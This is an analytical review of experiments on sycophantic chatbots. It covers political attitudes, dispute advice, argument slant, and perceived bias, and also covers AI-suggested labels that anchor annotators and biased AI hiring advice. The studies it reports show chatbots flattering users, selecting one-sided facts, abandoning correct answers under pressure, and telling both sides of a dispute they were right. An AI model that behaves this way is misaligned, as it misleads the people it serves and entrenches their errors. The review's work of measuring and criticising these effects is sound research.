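*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a second with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed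 to question them. The control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. Some people answer the same question differently the second time, whatever happens in between. The change in the group that talked about pets measures this drift, so subtracting it from another group's change leaves the effect of what the chatbot wrote about guns. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

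Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The abstract reports that the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarise the same experiments more cautiously. They report that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes and that the instructed models shifted them only sometimes, so the evidence that disagreement moderates people's views is weaker than the abstract suggests.

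Participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Both had instructions about which way to argue, so a reader with no opinion on guns would have had little reason to consider one more biased than the other.

In the example from the section on partisans, Democrats placed neutral at −2 and Republicans at 2, so an answer at 0 looked slanted to both. A chatbot that answers a Democrat at −2 and a Republican at 2 looks neutral to both. Its position shifts by four points depending on the user, but each user sees only one answer and can't notice the shift.

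### Separating facts from validation

A chatbot that agrees with people can influence them by supplying arguments for their side or by making them feel good about their opinion. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated these two effects. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots each came in two versions. One version gave facts about the topic, while the other only validated or disagreed with the participant's view, without giving any facts.

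The one-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's attitudes were, since the sycophantic chatbot had less effect without them. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This is a problem for anyone who evaluates chatbots by user satisfaction, because enjoyment and the change in opinion had largely different causes. A developer could remove the flattery, see satisfaction fall and conclude that the chatbot no longer influenced its users, even though it still gave them only the facts that supported their side. Checking the answers for errors might not help, because every fact in a one-sided selection can be true.

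### Advice about personal conflicts

Political questions seldom have an agreed answer, so it is hard to say how much agreement is too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses as a rough standard the verdicts of a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, eleven language models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. The forum has its own biases, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgements from crowdworkers.

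They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts, then read an AI's reply. The sycophantic reply told them they were in the right. The critical reply, which GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style, sided with the forum. As in the studies of edited answers, everyone who received a given version read the same text, so participants' opinions could not alter it.

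In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o in a live eight-turn chat. The model had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified (the sycophantic version) or unjustified (the critical version). The table shows the difference in people's scores, sycophantic minus critical, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the AI's replies |
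|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set replies, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Set replies, "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

With the set replies, people rated the version that contradicted the forum's verdict higher in quality. The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people had firmer views about a quarrel they had been in. The effects also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After the critical version, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after the sycophantic one.

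In the experiment with labels, people rated the same reply 0.64 points higher for quality when they believed a person had written it, and they trusted its writer's integrity more. But the sycophantic reply had about the same effect on their view of the dispute whether it was labeled as written by a person or by an AI.

None of the three experiments had a no-AI control, so the live chat's gap of 1.03 points could mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

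### How many people called the AI objective

A Stanford news article (2026) reports that participants called the sycophantic and critical AIs objective at the same rate, and suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The figures appear in a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). After the experiment, participants wrote down their impressions of the AI, and GPT-4o searched these comments for any mention of it being objective, fair or unbiased. GPT-4o found such mentions in 7 per cent of the comments on the sycophantic AI and 8 per cent of those on the critical AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

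These percentages are weaker evidence than the news article implies. More than nine in ten participants wrote nothing about the AI's objectivity, but they may have had clear opinions on it that nobody asked for. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory. The critical chatbot in the live chat was not objective either, because its instructions set its verdict before the chat began. One would expect equal shares if people had correctly seen the two chatbots as equally one-sided.

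This may also explain why the result differs so much from that of Rathje and colleagues, whose participants were asked to rate the chatbots' bias and rated the disagreeable ones as far more biased. Few people will mention objectivity unprompted, but many will use a bias scale to complain about a chatbot that argued with them. People may also suspect a political motive more readily when a chatbot disagrees with them about abortion than when it criticizes how they treated a friend.

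In the experiment with labels, Cheng and colleagues found that the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more the sycophantic reply strengthened their belief that they were right. That fits the idea that apparent neutrality makes agreement more persuasive. But people could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because the reply had convinced them.

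Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. If so, a rater could correctly report the content bias and remain unaware of the induced bias.

### Replies to fixed opening messages

Researchers can measure sycophancy without relying on the user's impression by counting the arguments in the chatbot's replies. But the user affects that count too, because someone who gives three reasons for being generous will probably get a reply about generosity, even from an impartial chatbot.

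Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists, addressed this in an experiment with 1,510 American adults, who each faced ten of 30 decisions. In one, participants had three dollars and could send any part of it to a stranger. The stranger would receive double the amount, with a small risk that the money would be lost. Before any contact with an AI, participants said whether they leaned towards sending a substantial amount, or little or nothing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to make the decision alone, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to a version instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

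Each chat began with a prewritten message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it, but the researchers also sent the 60 unedited messages (30 decisions with two leanings each) directly to the models and scored the first replies. Participants' later behaviour could not affect these scores. Another language model checked which arguments from a prepared list each reply contained, and its ratings of the conversations correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

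The next table shows how often the ChatGPT-like version mentioned a given argument in its first reply. The percentages follow from the paper's regression. "Higher" and "lower" refer to the two directions of each decision, such as sending more or less money.

| First replies | User leans higher | User leans lower |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the higher choice | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| Arguments for the lower choice | 17.3% | 30.2% |

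Changing the user's stated leaning from the lower to the higher choice made arguments for the higher choice 10.5 percentage points more common and arguments for the lower choice 12.9 points less common. Because only the stated leaning changed, the chatbot must have been responding to it. If the chatbot simply favoured generosity, it would mention the arguments for generosity equally often to both users, and the two percentages in each row would match.

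Conlon and Schwardmann add the two shifts to get 23.4 points, or 28.7 points in the full conversations. They describe the sum as how much more likely the chatbot is to raise an argument that supports the user, but the sum is twice the actual difference. On average, the first replies mentioned a supporting argument 31 per cent of the time and an opposing one 20 per cent of the time, a gap of about 12 points.

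### Slanted advice that brought people closer together

Having recorded the leanings in advance, Conlon and Schwardmann could also see whether the chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Without a chat, the average choices of the two groups differed by 1.03 standard deviations. The ChatGPT-like version lowered the choices of people who leaned higher by 0.113 and raised those of people who leaned lower by 0.103, so

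change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The gap shrank by about a fifth, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers in a survey expected the chatbot to widen it.

The likely explanation is that the replies contained useful information as well as a slant. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ChatGPT-like version did 0.12 standard deviations better. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users adjust for the slant because they expect a chatbot to take their side. Someone who expects six supporting arguments out of ten will learn little from getting six, but may still learn something from the four opposing ones.

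Sycophancy did have its own effect. The chatbot instructed to support the user reduced the gap by only 0.033, which was not clearly different from zero. Its extra sycophancy cancelled 0.18 standard deviations of the convergence seen with the other chatbot. Content bias can therefore push people towards their predisposition even when the conversation as a whole pulls them away from it. A study that compares only two chatbots, without a no-AI control, would miss the overall direction.

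Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, though the study did not ask them whether the chatbot was biased. This result is compatible with the finding by Rathje and colleagues that people preferred an agreeable chatbot to one that challenged them. People may like an ordinary amount of agreement and not want more.

### Comparing instructed chatbots with ordinary ones

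Ordinary chatbots may be much less sycophantic than those instructed to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the version instructed to support the user. Sycophancy had not clearly risen or fallen since 2024.

The objection applies differently to the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, who confirmed that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' behaviour about as often as commercial models did. Their critical chatbot was the unusual one, since few products treat everything a user has done as morally unacceptable.

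Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used four versions of the same chatbot. One was an ordinary model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. A mildly sycophantic version could criticise gently, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement before accuracy.

The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the chatbot to accept a wrong answer. In another, they gave the chatbot 1,591 disputes twice, once from each party's point of view, and counted how often it told both parties that they were not at fault. Comparing the two answers reveals shifts in its judgment that neither party could see from their own answer alone.

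| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Told both parties they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Next, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Ratings of the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

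The ratings therefore did not distinguish a chatbot that was right 60 per cent of the time under pressure from one that was right 9 per cent of the time. Participants could not see this difference because they discussed matters of opinion, while the accuracy test used factual questions. Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written. A language model graded the drafts without information about which version each person had used, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

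Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so the objective version may have been rated lower for sounding cold. The gap was widest for respect, which would fit that explanation. Cheng and colleagues did vary tone, and found that a warmer style did not significantly change how people judged the dispute or how highly they rated the replies.

### Perceived bias as a measure

A user may call a chatbot unbiased because its answers were balanced or because they matched what the user already thought. If everyone reads the same answers, researchers can compare how Democrats and Republicans rate them. If the chatbot adapts its answers to each user, both groups may report no slant even when each read answers that favored its own views, so their agreement is weak evidence that the chatbot is unbiased.

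Researchers could again hold the text constant by showing each transcript to people who did not take part in the conversation. If a Democrat calls a conversation fair, but both Democratic and Republican readers of the transcript see a slant to the left, the Democrat probably rated it as fair partly because the chatbot agreed with them. The readers would still have their own predispositions, but several of them could rate the same text.

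A further problem is that users rate a chatbot after it has had a chance to influence them. Suppose a Democrat who considers −2 neutral talks to a chatbot that argues from −6. At first the chatbot seems four points too far left. If the conversation moves the user's idea of neutral to −4, the perceived slant falls to two points, although the chatbot's position has not changed. Experiments by Rathje and colleagues show that attitudes can move in this way, but not whether people's idea of neutral moves with them. Asking people to rate a standard text before and after the conversation would help test this.

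Most of these conversations were also short. Those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study lasted about three minutes, and participants in Naveed and Fain's opinion study sent the chatbot an average of 3.4 messages per topic. Over longer periods, chatbots may become more agreeable as they learn about their users. In a study described by Penn State, 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The accumulated context made four of the five models more agreeable, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Scores for replies to a fixed opening message would not reflect that change.

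Sycophantic AI may also change its users. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and finds that sycophantic AI altered how people approached their closest relationships. Someone who is used to being agreed with may judge the next chatbot, or the next person, by a different standard.

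## Annotators who see an AI's proposed labels first

Researchers can measure the bias that an AI's proposed labels introduce by comparing how people label the same texts with and without them. This comparison matters in practice because many projects now have a language model propose labels and pay people to check them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes such an experiment, in which 410 crowdworkers produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York in 2022 about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Five workers labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

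The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had proposed. One group saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and another saw them in a line headed "Suggested tags from AI". The third group saw them already highlighted on the answer form.

The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose, by how many of the five workers had to choose a label for it to count.

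| Workers who chose the label | Control | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity, at 38 per cent. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI, so either naming AI as the source had little or no effect or many workers overlooked the two extra words.

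Workers took longer with suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each quote compared with 54 without, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with fairly obvious answers. The failure rate was about 12 per cent in all conditions.

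### A higher score for the same labels

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with human ones. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the human standard also contains, and recall is the share of the human labels that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high.

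The label "Basing decisions on data" was for speakers who had considered research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The control group's majority gave it to 4 of the 200 quotes, while the majority of workers who saw text suggestions gave it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score for this label was 0.36 against the control group's majority labels and 0.81 against those of the workers who saw suggestions. Both scores are possible only if GPT-4 proposed the label for 18 quotes. An appendix to the paper lists 12, but that figure appears to belong to Llama 3.1, the other model in the study.

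| "Basing decisions on data" | Control | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the majority labelled | 4 | 19 |
| Of these, quotes GPT-4 also labelled | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 4/18 = 0.22 | 15/18 = 0.83 |
| Recall | 4/4 = 1.00 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's 18 labels are the same in both columns, and only the human labels used to score them changed. Averaged over all 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions. The increase was largest for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The score stayed at 0.81 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", on which GPT-4 and the control group already largely agreed.

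The change could also mislead someone who only wanted to know what the speakers had said. In the control group's labels, data was the least common of three personal motives for health decisions, with 4 mentions, compared with 16 for getting back to normal and 21 for not wanting to catch the virus. In the labels from workers who saw text suggestions, data tied with getting back to normal. A health department that used those labels to plan a vaccination campaign might publish more statistics, even though the speakers had hardly mentioned data.

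### Agreement from a shared suggestion

Suppose a label does not fit a quote, and each annotator working alone has a 20 per cent chance of applying it by mistake. Two annotators will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the majority of five will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose an AI proposes the label and each annotator has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. Two annotators will agree 82 per cent of the time, almost always because both accept the wrong label, and the majority of five will be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

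Majority voting works when people's errors are independent, so hiring more annotators does not help if they all see the same suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* points out that studies that found pre-labelled data was high quality often measured quality by agreement. It also cites earlier work in which errors were more systematic after pre-labelling and more random when people worked from scratch.

Researchers can't detect the problem from the resulting labels either. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that when a model repeats the human annotators' errors, its labels match theirs, which limits every test that uses human labels as its standard.

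### Misled, or helped to notice?

The rise in agreement with GPT-4 does not prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. Workers had 20 labels to consider for every quote and could easily have missed some that fit. The suggestions may have drawn their attention to those labels.

People do miss labels. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) studied short sentences that the language-learning company Duolingo had labelled for what they imply about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Compared with a later, more careful set of labels, the routine ones had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but recall was often only about 0.5. A language model caught some cases that annotators had overlooked. However, Gao and colleagues revised the guidelines before rechecking and deliberately oversampled sentences on which the model and the annotators had disagreed,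 so annotators probably missed fewer labels in ordinary sentences.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained coders and five language models applied 72 labels to teachers' messages. The coders' labels overlapped more with one another than with the models' labels, which evaluators would normally count against the models. But an education expert who did not know the source of the labels preferred the human ones in only 51.5 per cent of decisive comparisons, a margin that chance could easily explain.

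The expert's preference varied greatly by label. When only a model had applied "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the expert endorsed it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when only a human had. For "Tiered Scaffolding", the figures were 27 per cent for models and 86 per cent for humans. These are one expert's judgements, often on small numbers of messages. GPT-4o lost about 60 per cent of its comparisons with the human coders. Of the five models, it is the closest to the GPT-4 that Schroeder and colleagues used, so this result makes it less likely that most of GPT-4's extra labels were improvements.

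A similar blind comparison would do much to settle the question for the vaccination quotes. Someone who knew the communities could compare the control group's labels with the assisted group's without knowing which were which. If they preferred the assisted labels, that would support the idea that workers had noticed more, but if they preferred the control group's, that would suggest GPT-4 had misled the assisted workers.

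Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. Five MIT students with months of training worked on 360 sentences from English learners' essays. For each sentence, one student corrected another student's analysis, and two others each corrected the output of a different parser (a program that analyses grammatical structure), either Turbo or RBG. The students did not know where the analyses came from. The researchers scored both parsers against all three corrected versions, by the percentage of words whose grammatical link and role matched.

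| Standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The students did not correct every mistake, and the parser output they started from affected the standards they produced. Each parser scored about 6 or 7 points higher on the standard made from its own output than on the human one. Each also scored 2 or 3 points higher on the standard made from the other parser's output, which could reflect errors that both parsers made or real improvements on the human analysis.

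Blind judges helped to separate these possibilities. They preferred the human version 74 to 85 per cent of the time when a student had approved an analysis that only one parser had proposed, but only 52 to 58 per cent of the time when both parsers had proposed it. Anchoring on errors peculiar to one parser clearly lowered quality, while accepting analyses that both proposed did little harm.

Researchers could score Llama's labels in the same way, against the standard from workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions. If the suggestions only helped workers see what was in the quotes, Llama's score should rise too. But Llama and GPT-4 agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the control group, so a rise could also come from a shared misunderstanding, and researchers would still need blind judges.

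Researchers can also plant wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped numbers and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they needed to understand the labelling rules to spot. Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they also had to supply the right figure. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the study cannot show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

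Suggestions may also make people less likely to notice what the AI has left out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) gave 18 clinicians medical notes with some annotations already filled in. The clinicians changed wrong labels but were slightly slower to reject passages that needed no label. They also added fewer annotations of their own, though they believed afterwards that they had been thorough.

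### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. In annotation, a hit is a label that the annotator gives to a quote it fits, and a false alarm is a label given to a quote it does not fit. If H is the share of fitting quotes that get the label and F the share of other quotes that get it, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

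criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a model in which each case produces some amount of evidence, and a person says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the difference in average evidence between the two kinds of case, in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those two averages, positive for strict people and negative for lenient ones.

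In this invented example, an annotator judges 200 quotes, and a label fits exactly 100 of them.

| Annotator | Hits | False alarms | Labels given | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Suggestions lower the threshold | 90 | 30 | 120 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Suggestions improve discrimination | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

For the first row, z(0.7) − z(0.1) ≈ 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81. Both kinds of suggestion help the annotator find 20 more fitting quotes, so a researcher who looked only for previously missed labels would think them equally useful. But they differ in the number of false alarms. A lower threshold makes the label 50 per cent more common without making the annotator any more accurate.

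If someone has no false alarms, z(F) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the count and one to the number of cases, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used both measures in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a theme was present, first in ten practice rounds with feedback and then in ten test rounds without it. A control group had no help. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70 per cent of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendations, another also saw an explanation, and the third also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

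All three kinds of recommendation lowered people's criterion relative to the control group, meaning that people became readier to say a theme was present. The drop was 0.19 for recommendations alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tool. Sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a theme was present, did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did overall accuracy.

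Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but participants were very cautious to begin with. The baseline criterion in their model was 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards the neutral point of zero. With a sensitivity of 1.5, for instance, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from 34 to 47 per cent and the false alarm rate from 3 to 6 per cent. That would be worthwhile in a word puzzle, but perhaps not in a criminal investigation, where a false alarm can mean accusing an innocent person.

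The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion 0.09 below the control group's, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that this design preserves people's own standards, but the result is also compatible with a small shift. The 0.09 difference is not far from the 0.19 for simple recommendations.

A change in criterion can even be the right response to good advice. If missed labels and false alarms are equally costly, the best threshold is

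likelihood ratio needed to say yes = P(label does not fit) / P(label fits)

When a label is equally likely to be wrong or right, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. If a suggested label is right three times out of four, the ratio falls to 1/3, so the annotator should accept the label on weaker evidence from the quote itself. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that an informative aid is best used with two criteria, a lenient one when the aid's output is yes and a strict one when it is no. Researchers should therefore estimate the criterion separately for suggested and unsuggested labels, because opposite shifts could cancel out in the average. Overreliance means lowering the criterion further than the quality of the suggestions justifies.

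The vaccination study does not allow this calculation because its quotes have no trusted labels. If the control group's majority were treated as the truth, every label that the suggestions helped workers notice would count as a false alarm.

### Experts and individual labels

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may follow suggestions more than experts would. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign 20 topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one document alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's precision against their labels was 44 per cent without suggestions and 71 per cent with them.

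The experts differed widely. One expert's kappa was 0.60 without suggestions and 0.62 with them, while another's was 0.29 without and 0.84 with. The documents also differed, so these figures do not measure each expert's susceptibility precisely. Choi and colleagues' significance test treats paragraphs as independent evidence, although only four people annotated them. The experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, unlike the crowdworkers.

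Knowledge of the task did not noticeably affect participants' criterion in the word-puzzle study, and Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible as novices. But their participants were members of the public, and the finding is about people's overall criterion, not how far a recommendation shifts it. A direct test would compare that shift between people with more and less knowledge of the task.

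Suggested labels do not always lower quality. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that pre-labelling made grammatical annotation faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. Their parser was highly accurate, so annotators had fewer errors to accept. Berzak and colleagues, by contrast, used parsers on learners' essays, a kind of text the parsers had not been trained on. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many wrong suggestions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, report that experts adopted 60 per cent of the arguments an AI had extracted, but that rate alone does not show whether the experts would have chosen the same arguments unaided.

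The same uncertainty applies to individual labels in the vaccination study. The control group gave "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 18 quotes for which GPT-4 had proposed it, and the assisted group gave it to 15. GPT-4 probably accounts for most of the 11 extra labels, but nobody can tell which ones, because the two groups were made up of different workers and even a second control group would have chosen somewhat differently from the first. The assisted group gave the label to four other quotes, for which GPT-4 had not proposed it. This could be chance, or workers may have become more willing to use the label after seeing it on other quotes.

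Researchers can identify individual changes only if they have each annotator's judgement from before and after the suggestion. Gao and colleagues have annotators decide before seeing the model's output, to reduce anchoring. However, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to, so this procedure could underestimate how much a suggestion would have influenced them if they had seen it first.

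## Biased AI advice in choosing job candidates

The bias in GPT-4's label suggestions was unplanned, so researchers had to work out afterwards which suggestions were wrong. Experimenters who write the AI's advice can choose the direction of its bias in advance. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, using simulated advice about job candidates.

Their data come from 528 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant screened résumés in four scenarios. Each scenario had a job description and five male candidates: two White men, two men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and a fifth man of another race whose résumé was for a different job. The first four were about equally qualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, and in most scenarios a green tick or red cross showed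 whether the AI recommended each candidate.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified fifth man had to choose two men of one race and one of the other. The researchers counted how often most of the chosen men were White.

The 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 design combines six kinds of advice, three racial comparisons, two levels of job status and two task orders. Eight of the jobs, such as nurse practitioner, had high status and pay, and eight, such as housekeeper, had low status and pay. Participants took a test of unconscious associations either before or after the résumé task. Each participant saw four of the six kinds of advice but only one racial comparison, one level of status and one order.

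The 575 participants completed 2,300 scenarios. The researchers dropped 345 in which the participant chose the unqualified man and 429 because of a mistake in the advice shown, which left 1,526. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so people without advice may have chosen him more often. If so, dropping those scenarios left a more attentive group in the no-advice results than in the others.

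### Making the candidates equal

ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each job, and 40 other people rated how qualified the candidates seemed, without seeing any names. To compare two histories, x and y, the researchers used an odds ratio,

OR = exp(|Bₓ − Bᵧ|)

where Bₓ and Bᵧ are the histories' estimated ratings in log-odds. A ratio of 1 means that they are equally good. For every possible set of four histories, the researchers added up the six ratios between pairs, and they kept the set with the lowest total.

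For 12 of the 16 jobs, the average ratio was 2 or less, which the researchers consider a weak difference. It was 4.4 for home health aides. Each history had only about five ratings, so the totals were noisy, and picking the lowest of 70 makes the chosen histories look more alike than they are. But the remaining differences would distort the racial comparison only if the better histories went more often to men of one race.

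The researchers then added names and memberships that signalled race. A Black candidate might be treasurer of the Black Student Union, while a White candidate called Gary O'Brien might be treasurer of the Student Union and belong to an English American heritage club.

### What each kind of advice isolates

Choices made without advice should reveal the participants' own preferences. Peng, Nushi and colleagues used similar reasoning in *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019). They fixed the mix of men and women among the candidates people saw, and attributed any remaining gap in hiring choices to the people choosing.

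Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White man. Comparing it with no advice estimates the effect of having advice at all. However, the no-advice scenario always came first so that the AI's picks couldn't influence it, and practice or tiredness could therefore contribute to any difference. Someone who accepts both neutral recommendations can still show a racial preference, because they have to choose a third person from the two remaining qualified men, only one of whom is White.

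Severely biased advice recommended both men of one race and neither man of the other. Moderately biased advice favoured White men as often as three real language models had in a simulation, or favoured non-White men at that same rate.

If an AI recommends White men for a management job and the participant chooses them, the participant may be following the AI or acting on a stereotype that links White men with high status. Advice that contradicts the stereotype, such as recommending the non-White men for the same job, serves as a control because the two explanations then predict opposite choices.

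Wilson and colleagues label the biased advice "congruent" or "incongruent" with stereotypes, but their moderate "congruent" advice favoured White men even for low-status jobs, because the real models had done so. The table therefore sorts the advice by the group it favoured. It shows how often the AI favoured White men, averaged over the three racial comparisons, and how often participants chose mostly White candidates.

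| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe, for White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate, for non-White men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for non-White men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

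Participants' choices with neutral AI advice did not differ significantly from their choices with no advice. When the AI was severely biased, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs followed its advice 90.4 per cent of the time when it fitted the stereotype and 90.7 per cent when it contradicted the stereotype. For low-status jobs, the figures were 86.2 and 84.8 per cent. If participants had mainly been acting on stereotypes, they would have followed stereotypical advice much more often than advice that contradicted the stereotype.

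Wilson and colleagues also conclude that people closely copied neutral and moderate advice, because their selection rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. This is weak evidence of copying for neutral advice, since people who ignored the AI and had no racial preference would also have selection rates near 50 per cent.

### How far the advice changed candidates' chances

The 90 per cent figure is the share of shortlists with a majority from the favoured group, not that group's share of the interviews. If p is the share of shortlists with a White majority, the average shortlist has 1 + p White men and 2 − p non-White men. There were two of each to choose from, so

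White men's chance of an interview = (1 + p) / 2

non-White men's chance of an interview = (2 − p) / 2

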